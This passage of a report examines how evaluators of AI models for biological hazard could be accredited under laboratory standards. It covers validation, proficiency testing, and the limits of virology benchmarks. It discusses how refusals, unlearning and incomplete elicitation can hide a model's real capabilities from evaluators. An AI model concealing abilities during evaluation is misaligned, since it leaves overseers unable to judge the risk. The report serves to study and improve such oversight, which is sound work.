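# Accrediting evaluators of biological AI models without an agreed hazard test

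## What it means to accredit an evaluator of biological AI

An evaluator tests artificial intelligence models for abilities that could help someone cause biological harm, such as coaching a novice through difficult laboratory work or designing a dangerous biological sequence, and reports the results. Some evaluators are teams inside the company that built the model, some are government institutes, and a few are independent organisations, called third-party evaluators. Evaluators' findings help companies decide whether to release a model and to whom, so it matters who vouches for them and against what standard.

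Medicine and manufacturing settled that question for their own laboratories with accreditation: formal recognition, by an authoritative body, that an organisation is competent to do specified tests or audits. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would extend accreditation to evaluators of AI in biology. They meet a difficulty that hardly arises with a routine blood test. An accreditation body checks a tester against a standard, and researchers have not agreed on a method for judging how hazardous a model is in biology. (Hazard here means what a model could contribute to harm. Risk also takes in who would use the model, with what resources, and how likely harm is.)

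### From accreditation body to evaluator to model

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). The British government's policy, set out in *Conformity assessment and accreditation*, is to have a single not-for-profit accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Neither body's job is to test products. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* describes certifiers as "the checkers" and the job of UKAS as to "check the checkers". For AI, the accreditation body would examine the evaluator, which would examine the model. A regulator, customer or court could then rely on the evaluator's report without repeating the test.

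NVLAP's procedure illustrates what the examination involves. A laboratory applies to an existing programme for its field, pays a fee, lists the tests it wants recognised and submits documents describing how it manages its work. NVLAP's assessors visit the site, and the laboratory must correct any problems they find. Where a programme requires it, the laboratory also takes part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and an organiser compares their results. A successful laboratory receives a certificate and a scope of accreditation, which lists the tests covered. NIST grants both for one year, after which the laboratory must show again that it meets the requirements. NVLAP itself follows an international standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, and belongs to an arrangement under which accreditation bodies in different countries recognise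 each other's laboratories.

Accreditation can be very narrow in scope. UKAS gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, which is not thereby accredited to test other samples for the same antigens, or saliva for different ones. Similarly, accreditation to put a fixed set of virology questions to a chatbot would not show that an evaluator could run a laboratory trial with human volunteers or test a model that produces DNA sequences.

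Accreditation is "solely a finding of laboratory competence", according to NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* (NVLAP) page, and does not guarantee a laboratory's results. It also does not make a laboratory independent of the company whose product it tests. NVLAP's rules, set out in *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020), open the programme to manufacturers' in-house laboratories as well as commercial, university and government ones, so an AI developer's own testing team could in principle apply. Anyone who wants evaluators to be independent as well as competent has to ask for that separately.

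### Three activities and two kinds of standard

People often use "accreditation" and "certification" as synonyms, which does some harm in this debate. Evaluation is the testing itself, and it produces a finding about a model. Certification is a statement by an approved body that a product, system or person meets a standard, so it needs a requirement to compare the finding with. Accreditation applies to the organisation that tests or certifies, so a developer could hold a certificate for a model but not accreditation for one.

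Commercial services that the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched in October 2026 show the difference in practice. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes one service that evaluates a finished chatbot or summarising tool, testing how well it performs and reporting its strengths and weaknesses. In another, BSI assesses how a company manages the risks of an AI product and issues a certificate if the company passes. A third covers biometric systems under the European Union's AI Act. BSI is still working towards official designation for that service, so it can help clients prepare but cannot yet issue the formal regulatory certificate. None of the three services deals with biological hazard.

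The standards also come in two kinds. A competence standard sets requirements for how a testing organisation works, including its staff, impartiality and records. The main one for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, and NVLAP assesses every applicant against it. A method standard sets out how to carry out a particular test and interpret the result. Leaman and Hackett define a test method as a "defined technical procedure to determine one or more specified characteristics" of a material or product, and a scope of accreditation lists methods of this sort. Most of the difficulty with biological AI comes from having a competence standard but no agreed method for testing hazard.

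An evaluator of biological AI could probably satisfy much of a competence standard today by keeping good records and declaring its conflicts of interest. The standard would not specify which tasks to set a model, what score should cause alarm, or how hard to work at elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that bring out a model's best performance. Each organisation now decides these things for itself. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds developers' biological evaluations difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological capabilities, wants evaluators to run the same test in the same configuration so that scores can be compared across models, but its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents this as work still to do.

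### The models, and who tests them now

A general-purpose model, usually a language model behind a chatbot or an AI agent, can do many tasks, including biological ones. A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and often outputs a sequence or structure rather than prose. Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, distinguishes their dangers in a way that many in the field follow. Language models mainly increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, because they give uplift, meaning that a person does better at a task with the model than without it. Some biological models can do that too, and can also increase the maximum harm an attack could do.

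Size is a poor guide to which biological models matter. Commenting on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a US research centre, said the largest biological model she knew of was Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It was smaller than the leading general-purpose models, but she argued that its training data might give it more worrying biological abilities. She thought the government should test only a very small number of biological models, and wanted officials to choose them by training data, generality and the ability to work with other models as well as by computing power. She also noted that the distinction between biological and language models is becoming less clear, since language models can now operate biological ones directly.

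Developers do much of the testing themselves and summarise it in the reports, or "system cards", that accompany new models. The main government tester in the United States is NIST's AI centre, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called CAISSI since 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but does not say how many concerned biology. It adds that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none so that the centre's staff could see what the models could do. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed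 up to £200 million more. Part of the lab's task is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

There are few private evaluators. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen evaluation organisations exist in the world, across all subjects. Developers largely set the terms on which evaluators work. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release in September 2026, but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Sometimes no outsider reports at all. A forum post of September 2026, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, faulted Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment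 of the non-public evidence behind its judgement of that model's chemical and biological risks.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, says that safety claims about AI "rely entirely" on tests that companies run or on vendors that companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given CAISI's work, but the description is fair for the private market. Demand for outside testers is also growing. In late September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The document created no way to tell whether an auditor or evaluator is competent.

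### The Johns Hopkins proposal

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had proposed such a means a year earlier. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public where federal rules, or the lack of clear ones, were holding AI back. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), the centre's reply of 27 October, named two obstacles, the government's delay in updating its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and uncertainty over who pays if an AI model helps someone cause biological harm. To address the uncertainty, the reply recommended an accreditation and certification programme at NIST.

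Under the programme, the administration would first direct CAISI to issue biosecurity standards, after public comment and consultation with interested parties. The standards would cover capability evaluations and mitigations, the safeguards a developer adds when a model turns out to be capable. The administration would then direct NVLAP to accredit third parties, which would certify companies that comply with the standards. It would also work with Congress to override a narrow set of state AI laws on national security matters such as biosecurity.

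Hopkins and colleagues ask NVLAP to accredit organisations that issue certificates. But NVLAP accredits laboratories to perform tests, and NIST says that it neither certifies products nor operates a certification programme. NVLAP could widen its remit to include certifiers. Alternatively, accredited laboratories could do the testing and another organisation could issue certificates based on their reports. NVLAP already expects its laboratories' reports to be used this way. The proposal still needs to choose between these options, because the choice would determine who is responsible for a bad certificate.

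Hopkins and colleagues' first reason for involving private testers is capacity. CAISI ran its evaluations in house, which they call "unscalable" if the country wants to test many models and still bring them to market quickly. A developer waiting to be tested would have to delay its product or release it untested and accept the legal exposure. The strength of this argument depends on how many models need testing. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations suggest that a government institute can keep up with a handful of leading developers, and a few months earlier Hopkins thought that very few biological models merited its attention. The argument is stronger for the many smaller developers who would like proof of good conduct but have no prospect of being tested by CAISI.

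Hopkins and colleagues give more space to liability. Section 230, a 1996 provision, broadly protects American websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It is doubtful that it also protects a company whose model writes the text itself. Hopkins and colleagues cite Justice Neil Gorsuch, who suggested in the 2023 case *Gonzalez v. Google* that it would not. They call his remark dicta, meaning a passing comment in a judicial opinion, but the words they quote come from the oral argument, which carries even less weight. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding the point. If the protection fails, ordinary tort law applies, and a developer is most exposed when it has fallen short of the industry's best practice. In biology, the largest companies set that practice by running a shared group of expensive tests. A start-up or university team that cannot afford these tests is therefore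 exposed because it is small, even if its model is no more dangerous than others.

Such a developer could show its certificate to a court. Hopkins and colleagues think it would probably count as "strong evidence" that the company had followed best practice, and would "effectively shield" it from claims. The second claim is stronger than the first, because a jury can hear strong evidence of reasonable care and still find against the defendant, and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely ask what the certificate had measured. California's SB 813, which Hopkins and colleagues criticise on other grounds, offered certified developers firmer protection by writing a presumption of reasonable care into the statute.

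The last reason is that, when they wrote, CAISI had issued no standard for what companies should do if their models developed worrying biological capabilities. CAISI has since lent its name to a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, and it does not define what result a company or certifier should consider good enough.

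The first obstacle to the Johns Hopkins plan is that the standard does not exist yet, and NVLAP cannot accredit anyone until CAISI's successor writes it. Under a similar proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center, licensed private auditors would also depend on technical standards from NIST or CAISI.

NVLAP's own rules leave slightly more room than this. Anyone who asks NVLAP to set up a new programme must name the standards or test methods it will use and the organisations responsible for them, which no one could do today for biological AI. Congress or the administration can also order a programme without such a request. In that case, NVLAP announces the programme's purpose and general scope, then works out the technical requirements with outside experts, typically in public workshops. The government could therefore open a programme for evaluators of biological AI before a standard existed, but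 the workshops would have to produce or find test methods before NVLAP could accredit the first laboratory to use them.

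## What accreditation demands of a test method

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), sets out what a laboratory must show about whichever methods it uses, but contains no test methods itself. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model a fixed set of virology questions, reports the percentage of correct answers, and wants accreditation for this test. This is about the simplest biological test there is, so it has the best chance of meeting the standard.

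### Scope and choice of method

The evaluator first has to write its scope. ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies (now Global ACI), publishes a guideline on describing scopes so that accreditation bodies in different countries do it consistently. Today the evaluator could reasonably list the share of correct answers that a language model gives to a named version of the question set, with stated tools and settings, but it could not credibly list "biological hazard of a language model".

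Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that findings about AI should be just as narrow, covering only the version, components and conditions that the evaluator examined, not a developer or a family of models in general. Such a narrow scope and finding would be honest, but of limited help to a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

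The standard is permissive about the choice of method. If the customer does not name one, the laboratory picks a method and informs the customer. European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods* explains that the recommended sources include international and national standards, reputable technical organisations, scientific journals and equipment manufacturers. Laboratories may also use methods they developed themselves. According to OLAS's *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), written for applicants to Luxembourg's accreditation body, such methods must suit their purpose and the laboratory must have validated them. An evaluator of biological AI can therefore apply for accreditation without a consensus method.

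A consensus method would save an evaluator work. A laboratory that adopts a standard method only has to verify that it can perform the method to the required level. A laboratory that uses its own method, or uses a standard method outside its intended scope, has to validate the method, which takes more evidence.

Asked whether a method written by a customer, such as a car manufacturer, counts as standard, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, defined a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It added that a standard method should state how well it performs and be publicly available. On this definition, an AI developer's in-house biology test does not become a standard method just because the developer gives it to several contractors. Public availability is also a problem, since evaluators often keep biology questions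 private. They do so partly because some questions are sensitive and partly because published answers can end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators might publish the procedure and its performance but withhold the questions, though the definition does not settle whether that would be enough. OLAS is a little less strict. It lets its technical auditors decide and accepts that publication in a scientific journal can give a method the status of a reference.

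A laboratory may deviate from its method only if it has documented and technically justified the deviation, an authorised person has approved it, and the customer has accepted it. PJLA (2023), an American accreditation body, reproduces this clause in its training material. The rule would improve on present practice. Had SecureBio been accredited when OpenAI cut short its time with Astra, it would have had to record what it left out and justify the shortened test on technical grounds. The customer's acceptance is a weaker protection here than in most laboratories, because a developer waiting to release a model may be content with a less thorough search, whereas someone buying a drinking water test wants any contaminant found.

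### Validation

Validation is the most demanding step for biological AI. INAB, the Irish accreditation body, defines it as confirming by objective evidence that a method meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Under ISO/IEC 17025 it must be as extensive as the application requires, so the amount of evidence depends on what the evaluator says its test is for. An evaluator that compares models on one set of virology questions needs to show that the score is stable and the marking is right. If it is judging whether a model would help a novice cause harm, it needs evidence that connects the score to that kind of help.

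OLAS grants accreditation only if the laboratory has completed the validation by the time of the audit, and the laboratory's file must conclude whether the method is fit for its purpose. Some AI laws require less. Kalkar and colleagues quote California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, as asking organisations seeking official designation as verifiers for "documented methods", but a laboratory can document a method thoroughly without evidence that it works.

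The standard lists six validation techniques and allows a laboratory to use one or several. Three of them examine the method itself. The laboratory can assess the factors that influence the result, deliberately vary conditions to see whether the result holds, or estimate the uncertainty from its understanding of the method. In a microbiology laboratory, the conditions might be the incubator temperature or the volume of liquid dispensed. In a model evaluation, they would be the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools available and the reasoning effort, which sets how much computation the model uses before it answers. An evaluator with enough time and access could do all of this now and learn how much its score depends on its own choices.

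The other three techniques look outside the method, and they are much harder for a biological evaluation:

- The laboratory can run the method on a reference standard or reference material, whose true value it knows. No one has a language model with a known level of biological hazard.
- It can compare the results with those of another validated method. A laboratory trial, in which volunteers attempt harmless practical tasks with and without a model, is the most plausible comparator for a question set. But someone would first have to validate the trial as a measure of help with real attacks, and nobody can ethically observe one of those.
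- It can compare its results with other laboratories' results. This shows whether evaluators agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

Because the standard does not require an outside check, an evaluator could in principle validate its question set with the inside techniques alone. An assessor might reasonably accept that for a scope limited to the score. It would not support a scope that mentioned hazard, since there is little evidence that biological test scores reflect real-world danger. The lack of a consensus method is therefore a smaller problem than the lack of anything to validate a method against. Even if a committee agreed on a virology test, evaluators would still not know how the difference between scores of 44% and 62% relates to harm.

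The rules also allow laboratories to share the work of validation. OLAS treats a method as standard if an independent body has validated it under ISO 16140-2 (a food microbiology protocol) or an equivalent. A similar rule for AI would let one well-funded organisation validate a biology test, and each small evaluator would then only have to verify that it could run the test properly. This would considerably reduce the cost of validation, but it would not supply the missing reference.

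### Uncertainty and reference items

A laboratory that reports a number has to report its uncertainty too. For the question set, elementary statistics gives part of that uncertainty. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that answers 44 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 54%. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. For more complicated cases, evaluators have tools in NIST's 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation, which *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites.

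The formula treats the questions as a random sample from all the questions that the evaluator might have asked. It doesn't account for errors in elicitation, which mostly lower the score, because poor prompts, too few attempts or active safeguards can hide an ability but good prompts cannot create one. An evaluator may therefore report 44% plus or minus 10 points for a model that could have scored 62% with more effort on elicitation. A score can also be too high, for instance if the answers were in the training data or the marking was lenient.

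OLAS's checklist also has a gap that matters for biology. It requires an uncertainty estimate for quantitative methods but marks the item as not applicable to qualitative ones. An evaluator would have to estimate the uncertainty of a percentage on a virology test, but might not have to for a panel's conclusion that a model gives a novice "meaningful help", which a regulator would probably act on first.

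Laboratories normally tie their measurements to the International System of Units (SI) through a chain of calibrations or through certified reference materials, which are samples whose properties a competent producer has measured. Where this is impossible, accreditation standards allow an alternative. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from the Australian accreditation body NATA, describes the one for inspection bodies. They may refer instead to a clearly described procedure or consensus standard that is accepted as fit for the intended use, and must confirm it by suitable comparison. ISO/IEC 17025 has a similar provision for laboratories. Biological hazard has no SI unit, so an evaluator would need this alternative, but there is no agreed procedure to use yet.

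Evaluators could still make reference items for a narrower purpose. Chemists sometimes prepare a test sample by adding a known amount of a substance to a material that contains none. Similarly, a developcould train a small model on a set of invented, harmless facts that no other model or data source could supply, then give it to several evaluators to see how many facts each one recovers. In their protocol for chemical laboratories, Thompson et al. (2006) note that an added substance may be more loosely bound than one that occurs naturally, which makes it unrealistically easy to recover. Facts planted in a model late in training might likewise be easier to draw out than knowledge it acquired gradually, or they might be harder. Even with this flaw, a planted model would test how good an evaluator is at elicitation, though not how dangerous any real model is.

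### Proficiency testing

UKAS values proficiency testing because it can expose biases and procedural faults that a laboratory's internal checks miss. ISO/IEC 17043 governs the organisations that run proficiency testing schemes. NATA's *Transition Policy for the implementation of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023) records that the current edition replaced the 2010 one in May 2023. The standard distinguishes proficiency testing from other comparisons between laboratories by its purpose, which is for the organiser to judge each participant against criteria fixed in advance.

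Biological AI appears to have no proficiency testing scheme, but that alone would not block accreditation. ILAC (2024) treats participation as mandatory only where a scheme is available, appropriate and necessary, and does not count a scheme as available if a provider would first have to develop it. A laboratory may also take part in a scheme that covers only an important part of its work. If nothing suitable exists, the laboratory must justify another way of checking its results, and the accreditation body must verify that the alternative ensures valid results. This raises the problem of validation again. Accreditation bodies enforce their policies on proficiency testing. IAS (2024), for instance, raises a formal non-conformity against a laboratory whose proficiency testing plan does not suit its scope.

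Governments have come closest to a proficiency-testing scheme. Their AI institutes formed an international network in 2024, now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes joint testing exercises as part of the network's purpose. To turn such an exercise into a proficiency test, the organisers would need criteria fixed in advance and a value to judge the participants against.

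The usual statistic is the z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / σ

Here x is a participant's result, and the assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the true answer. Thompson et al. insist that σ should express the precision that users need, which may differ from how much participants' results vary, and that the organiser should announce σ before the test. They class results with z between −2 and 2 as satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is questionable, and one beyond 3 calls for the laboratory to find and correct the cause. ISO 13528, the statistical standard for these schemes, uses the same cut-offs, as quoted in MitoFit's *high-resolution terminology*.

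In a hypothetical round, five evaluators give the same virology questions to the same model. The organiser does not independently know the right score, so it takes the median of the five results as the assigned value and sets σ at 4 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Score | z, if the assigned value is the median (44%) | z, if the assigned value is 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | −0.75 | −5.25 |
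| B | 43% | −0.25 | −4.75 |
| C | 44% | 0 | −4.5 |
| D | 45% | 0.25 | −4.25 |
| E | 62% | 4.5 | 0 |

With the median as the assigned value, evaluator E fails by a wide margin and the other four pass comfortably. Suppose that E ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, while the others left it at the default setting. E may then have measured the model's ability best. If 62% is the right assigned value, the other four have failed. The organiser cannot determine from the five scores alone which column to use.

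Statistical checks on the consensus would not help either. Thompson et al. recommend treating z-scores with caution if the squared uncertainty of the assigned value exceeds a tenth of σ², which is 1.6 here. If an organiser excluded E as a blunder, the other four results would have a standard error of about 0.85, or about 0.7 when squared. The consensus would pass the check because those four evaluators made the same choice.

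Chemists have good reason to trust a consensus. Thompson et al. report long experience that it usually lies very close to values from expert laboratories, certified materials and prepared samples. Evaluators of biological AI have no such values to compare a consensus with. The protocol also warns that if most participants are biased, an unbiased one may unfairly receive an extreme score, and that a bias shared by all participants can go unnoticed, though this is rare in practice except in small groups that use the same method. Evaluators of biological AI are a small group and may well rely on similar default settings. Under the protocol, a consensus from fewer than about 15 participants is too uncertain, and a round on biology might struggle to attract that many.

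One reasonable defence of the consensus approach is to define the quantity by the procedure. Chemists do this when a result depends on how they carry out the analysis, and Thompson et al. advise calculating the assigned value from a clearly specified procedure in such cases. If the scheme's rules prescribed the default reasoning effort, E broke them and its z-score of 4.5 correctly shows that. But then the rule-makers have decided how hard evaluators should try, and a passing score shows that an evaluator followed the rules. If the rules prescribed maximum effort instead, A to D would be at fault. A proficiency scheme for biological AI would therefore need a standard for elicitation before it could score anyone fairly.

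A z-score above 3 is a reason to investigate, and E might be wrong after all, perhaps because its copy of the model could look up the answers. But ILAC requires the accreditation body to check that a laboratory with unsatisfactory results has taken prompt corrective action. E could show that reasoning effort explains the gap, and a competent assessor should accept this, but it would be easier and cheaper for E to run the next model the way everyone else does.

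### Decision rule, surveillance and withdrawal

A laboratory can report only a score, but if the customer wants a pass or fail, ISO/IEC 17025 requires a decision rule, which states how the laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it compares a result with a limit. Suppose the limit on the virology test is 50% and a model scores 44%, with an interval from 34% to 54%. The model passes under a simple rule that compares only the score with the limit, but not under a cautious rule that requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. The case for caution is strong for biological hazard, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one.

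An evaluator could adopt either rule today if it had a meaningful limit, but legislators have mostly written limits of another kind. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can convert a percentage on a virology test into an expected number of deaths. Kalkar and colleagues would not let evaluators decide for themselves which risks justify government action. But they want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, which may often be the accurate one for biology and would stop a developer from gaming an assessment by withholding information.

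Accreditation bodies keep accredited laboratories under surveillance. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a review for the British communications regulator, looked at 11 schemes in five sectors and found that most require periodic renewal, often every year. An accreditation body can also suspend a laboratory or withdraw its accreditation. In a typical example from the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Publication of ISO IEC 17020:2026*, inspection bodies that have not moved to the new edition of their standard by 27 March 2029 will face suspension and may no longer issue accredited reports. An evaluator could supply what surveillance requires, such as records, evidence of corrected faults and results from any comparisons with other evaluators.

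An accredited evaluator's methods would become outdated between visits. Under the clause that OLAS quotes, a laboratory that changes a validated method must determine the effect of the change and revalidate the method if the original validation is affected. Evaluators change their methods often, because new models come with new tools and respond to different prompts. An evaluator that kept its method fixed would have its paperwork in order but would elicit less and less of what new models can do, while one that kept its method current would be validating constantly. The review for Ofcom found a similar problem in AI schemes generally, where long reviews delayed a scheme that soon had to be reviewed again, and it therefore recommended principles over detailed rules. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a bill introduced in Ohio would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods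 became obsolete, even if the verifier had done nothing else wrong.

### Inspection and the verification of claims

Two neighbouring standards rely more on expert judgement, which makes them attractive for a field without settled tests. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which a qualified person examines something, such as a lift or an industrial plant, and may use professional judgement to decide whether it meets general requirements. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026* lists cybersecurity among the sectors where the standard applies. If a panel of virologists read a model's conversations and judged how much they would help a novice, their work would be closer to inspection than to laboratory testing.

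The new edition appeared in March 2026, and UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years to adopt it. According to NATA, the new edition requires a body to determine what competence its staff need, including for professional judgement, and to observe each inspector at work unless it has other good evidence of their competence. If no method exists, the body must develop one. Inspection also has explicit classes of independence, which would help a regulator who cares whether the evaluator has ties to the developer.

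The 2026 edition newly requires validation of non-standard methods, so choosing inspection no longer avoids validation, if it ever did. NATA's commentary describes such methods as modified versions of an existing standard, and validation as confirming that the modifications give accurate and repeatable results. It is therefore unclear how much evidence a body needs for a method it wrote from scratch, as a biology panel would have to. An inspection body that also ran tests would still face the laboratory requirements, because ILAC expects it to take ISO/IEC 17025 into account for its testing.

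Schemes can also check expert judgement for proficiency. ISO (2022) allows organisers to apply the statistics of ISO 13528 to expert opinions that they can compare with an independent reference value or a consensus. Investigations of lift failures have provided a rough reference for lift inspectors' judgements. Virologists who judge AI models have no comparable record of outcomes, so a scheme would have to rely on consensus again. Kalkar and colleagues doubt that a consensus among today's evaluators would be very independent. They cite research that found close social and professional ties between evaluators and AI company staff, and similar views about which risks matter.

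ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that validate or verify claims. A body verifies a claim about something that has already happened, such as a company's report of last year's greenhouse gas emissions, by checking whether it is true. It validates a claim about the future by checking whether it is plausible, which is different from validating a test method. In either case the body works from the evidence behind the claim, under a programme that sets the requirements and the level of assurance, so it does not have to measure everything itself.

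For biological AI, the claim would come from the developer. The most useful claim to check would be that a model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, but a verification body would lack the same evidence that a laboratory lacks. It would be easier to verify that the developer ran certain evaluations on a certain version of the model, in the way it describes, and got the results it reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that accompany new models, already offers criteria that a body could use to check such an account. A verifier could confirm that a developer had reported its virology test completely and accurately without judging whether the test was a good one.

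## Why tests of general-purpose models do not settle biological hazard

Developers give general-purpose models many biology tests, and the models keep improving at them, but specialists disagree about how much danger the results show. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that there is not yet a scientific consensus on the level of risk AI poses in biology.

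Evaluators can test whether a model can break into computers by building a network and letting the model attack it, but biology has no equivalent test. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank Rand, says in the same article that "you can't test biology end to end", so evaluators test something related and infer the rest.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to review what biosecurity evaluations of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Evaluators mainly use benchmarks of knowledge and troubleshooting, red-teaming by experts, uplift studies and tests of safeguards, and the inference from test results to hazard fails at a different point in each.

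### Knowledge and troubleshooting benchmarks

Evaluators usually score a model on a benchmark by its percentage of right answers, which they compare with the score of human experts. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), an early benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, according to *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025). The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work, with 322 questions on practical problems such as what has most likely gone wrong in an experiment. SecureBio developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

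Models outscored the experts on this test in 2025. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that nearly every model did better than virologists with doctorates, even in the virologists' own areas. In a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who co-authored the largest wet-lab trial of AI assistance writes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their specialties.

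A low score on a benchmark like this used to offer some reassurance, because a model that could not answer questions a working virologist can answer was unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through the work. The METR post says that companies relied on scores below the expert level to help rule out risk, and that they can no longer do so because models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. A high score shows that a model can answer well-formed questions, but not that it could coach a beginner, who may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

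This loss of usefulness is one form of saturation. Another occurs when scores get so close to the maximum that a test cannot tell models apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judged that publicly described benchmarks saturate rapidly. It also found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's model reports, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Harder questions will separate models again for a while, but failing a very hard test is less reassuring than failing an easier one, since a model that cannot answer the hardest questions a virologist can devise might still give a beginner dangerous help.

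Ackerman and colleagues argue that an overall percentage could mislead even before a test saturates. In their example, a model fails 75% of the questions about hands-on know-how but is still dangerous, because the 25% it gets right together amount to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. They also object that existing benchmarks do not distinguish between attackers. A state programme would ask about advanced techniques, whereas a small extremist cell would ask basic questions, and they think the cell is more likely to attempt an attack and more likely to benefit from the model. Finally, benchmarks mostly leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as keeping it secret.

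Ackerman and colleagues' alternative derives its questions from the tasks an attacker would have to complete. This lets evaluators see which tasks a model helps with, which should make scores easier to interpret. But they concede that, to their knowledge, nobody who builds benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the list of tasks rests on past cases and deduction.

A benchmark score can overstate a model's knowledge if answers leak into the training data, and understate it if developers use the benchmark to train the model to forget. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTIER* that researchers have used the biology part of WMDP for this kind of training, called "unlearning". A model trained this way might fail those questions and still know a good deal about neighbouring ones. Restricting access to the questions helps against leaks. According to the Frontier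 Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the AI industry's safety body, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the Virology Capabilities Test. The safety teams presumably include those of the companies whose models are tested, so an outsider has to trust the companies to keep the questions out of training.

### Refusals and the wrong model

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks, from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code for laboratory machines, into one score. Scores have risen clearly across successive generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky biology questions. SecureBio says the refusals do not change the overall trend and models keep improving on the tasks they answer.

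Counting refusals as wrong answers is probably good enough for tracking a trend across the industry, but it is a serious problem for a finding about one model. Suppose a new model could answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but refuses 30, spread evenly across those it knows and those it does not. It gets 49 right, so an older model that refuses nothing and gets 55 right would look more capable. Leaving refused questions out of the count brings the new model back to 70% (49 of 70), but only because the refusals in this example are spread evenly. Real safeguards aim at the most dangerous questions, so an evaluator who drops the refused questions keeps those that matter least for hazard.

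Testing a version without safeguards, as CAISI has often done, avoids the problem, but SecureBio says that outside evaluators' access varies by developer. An evaluator with only the public product may end up testing a different model. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biology score obtained through the public product would mostly reflect Opus 4.8.

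Elicitation also depends on the tools that the evaluator connects to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools have capabilities that evaluating either alone does not readily reveal. Testing a chatbot on a question set would miss those capabilities, however carefully the evaluator prompted it.

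### Expert red-teaming

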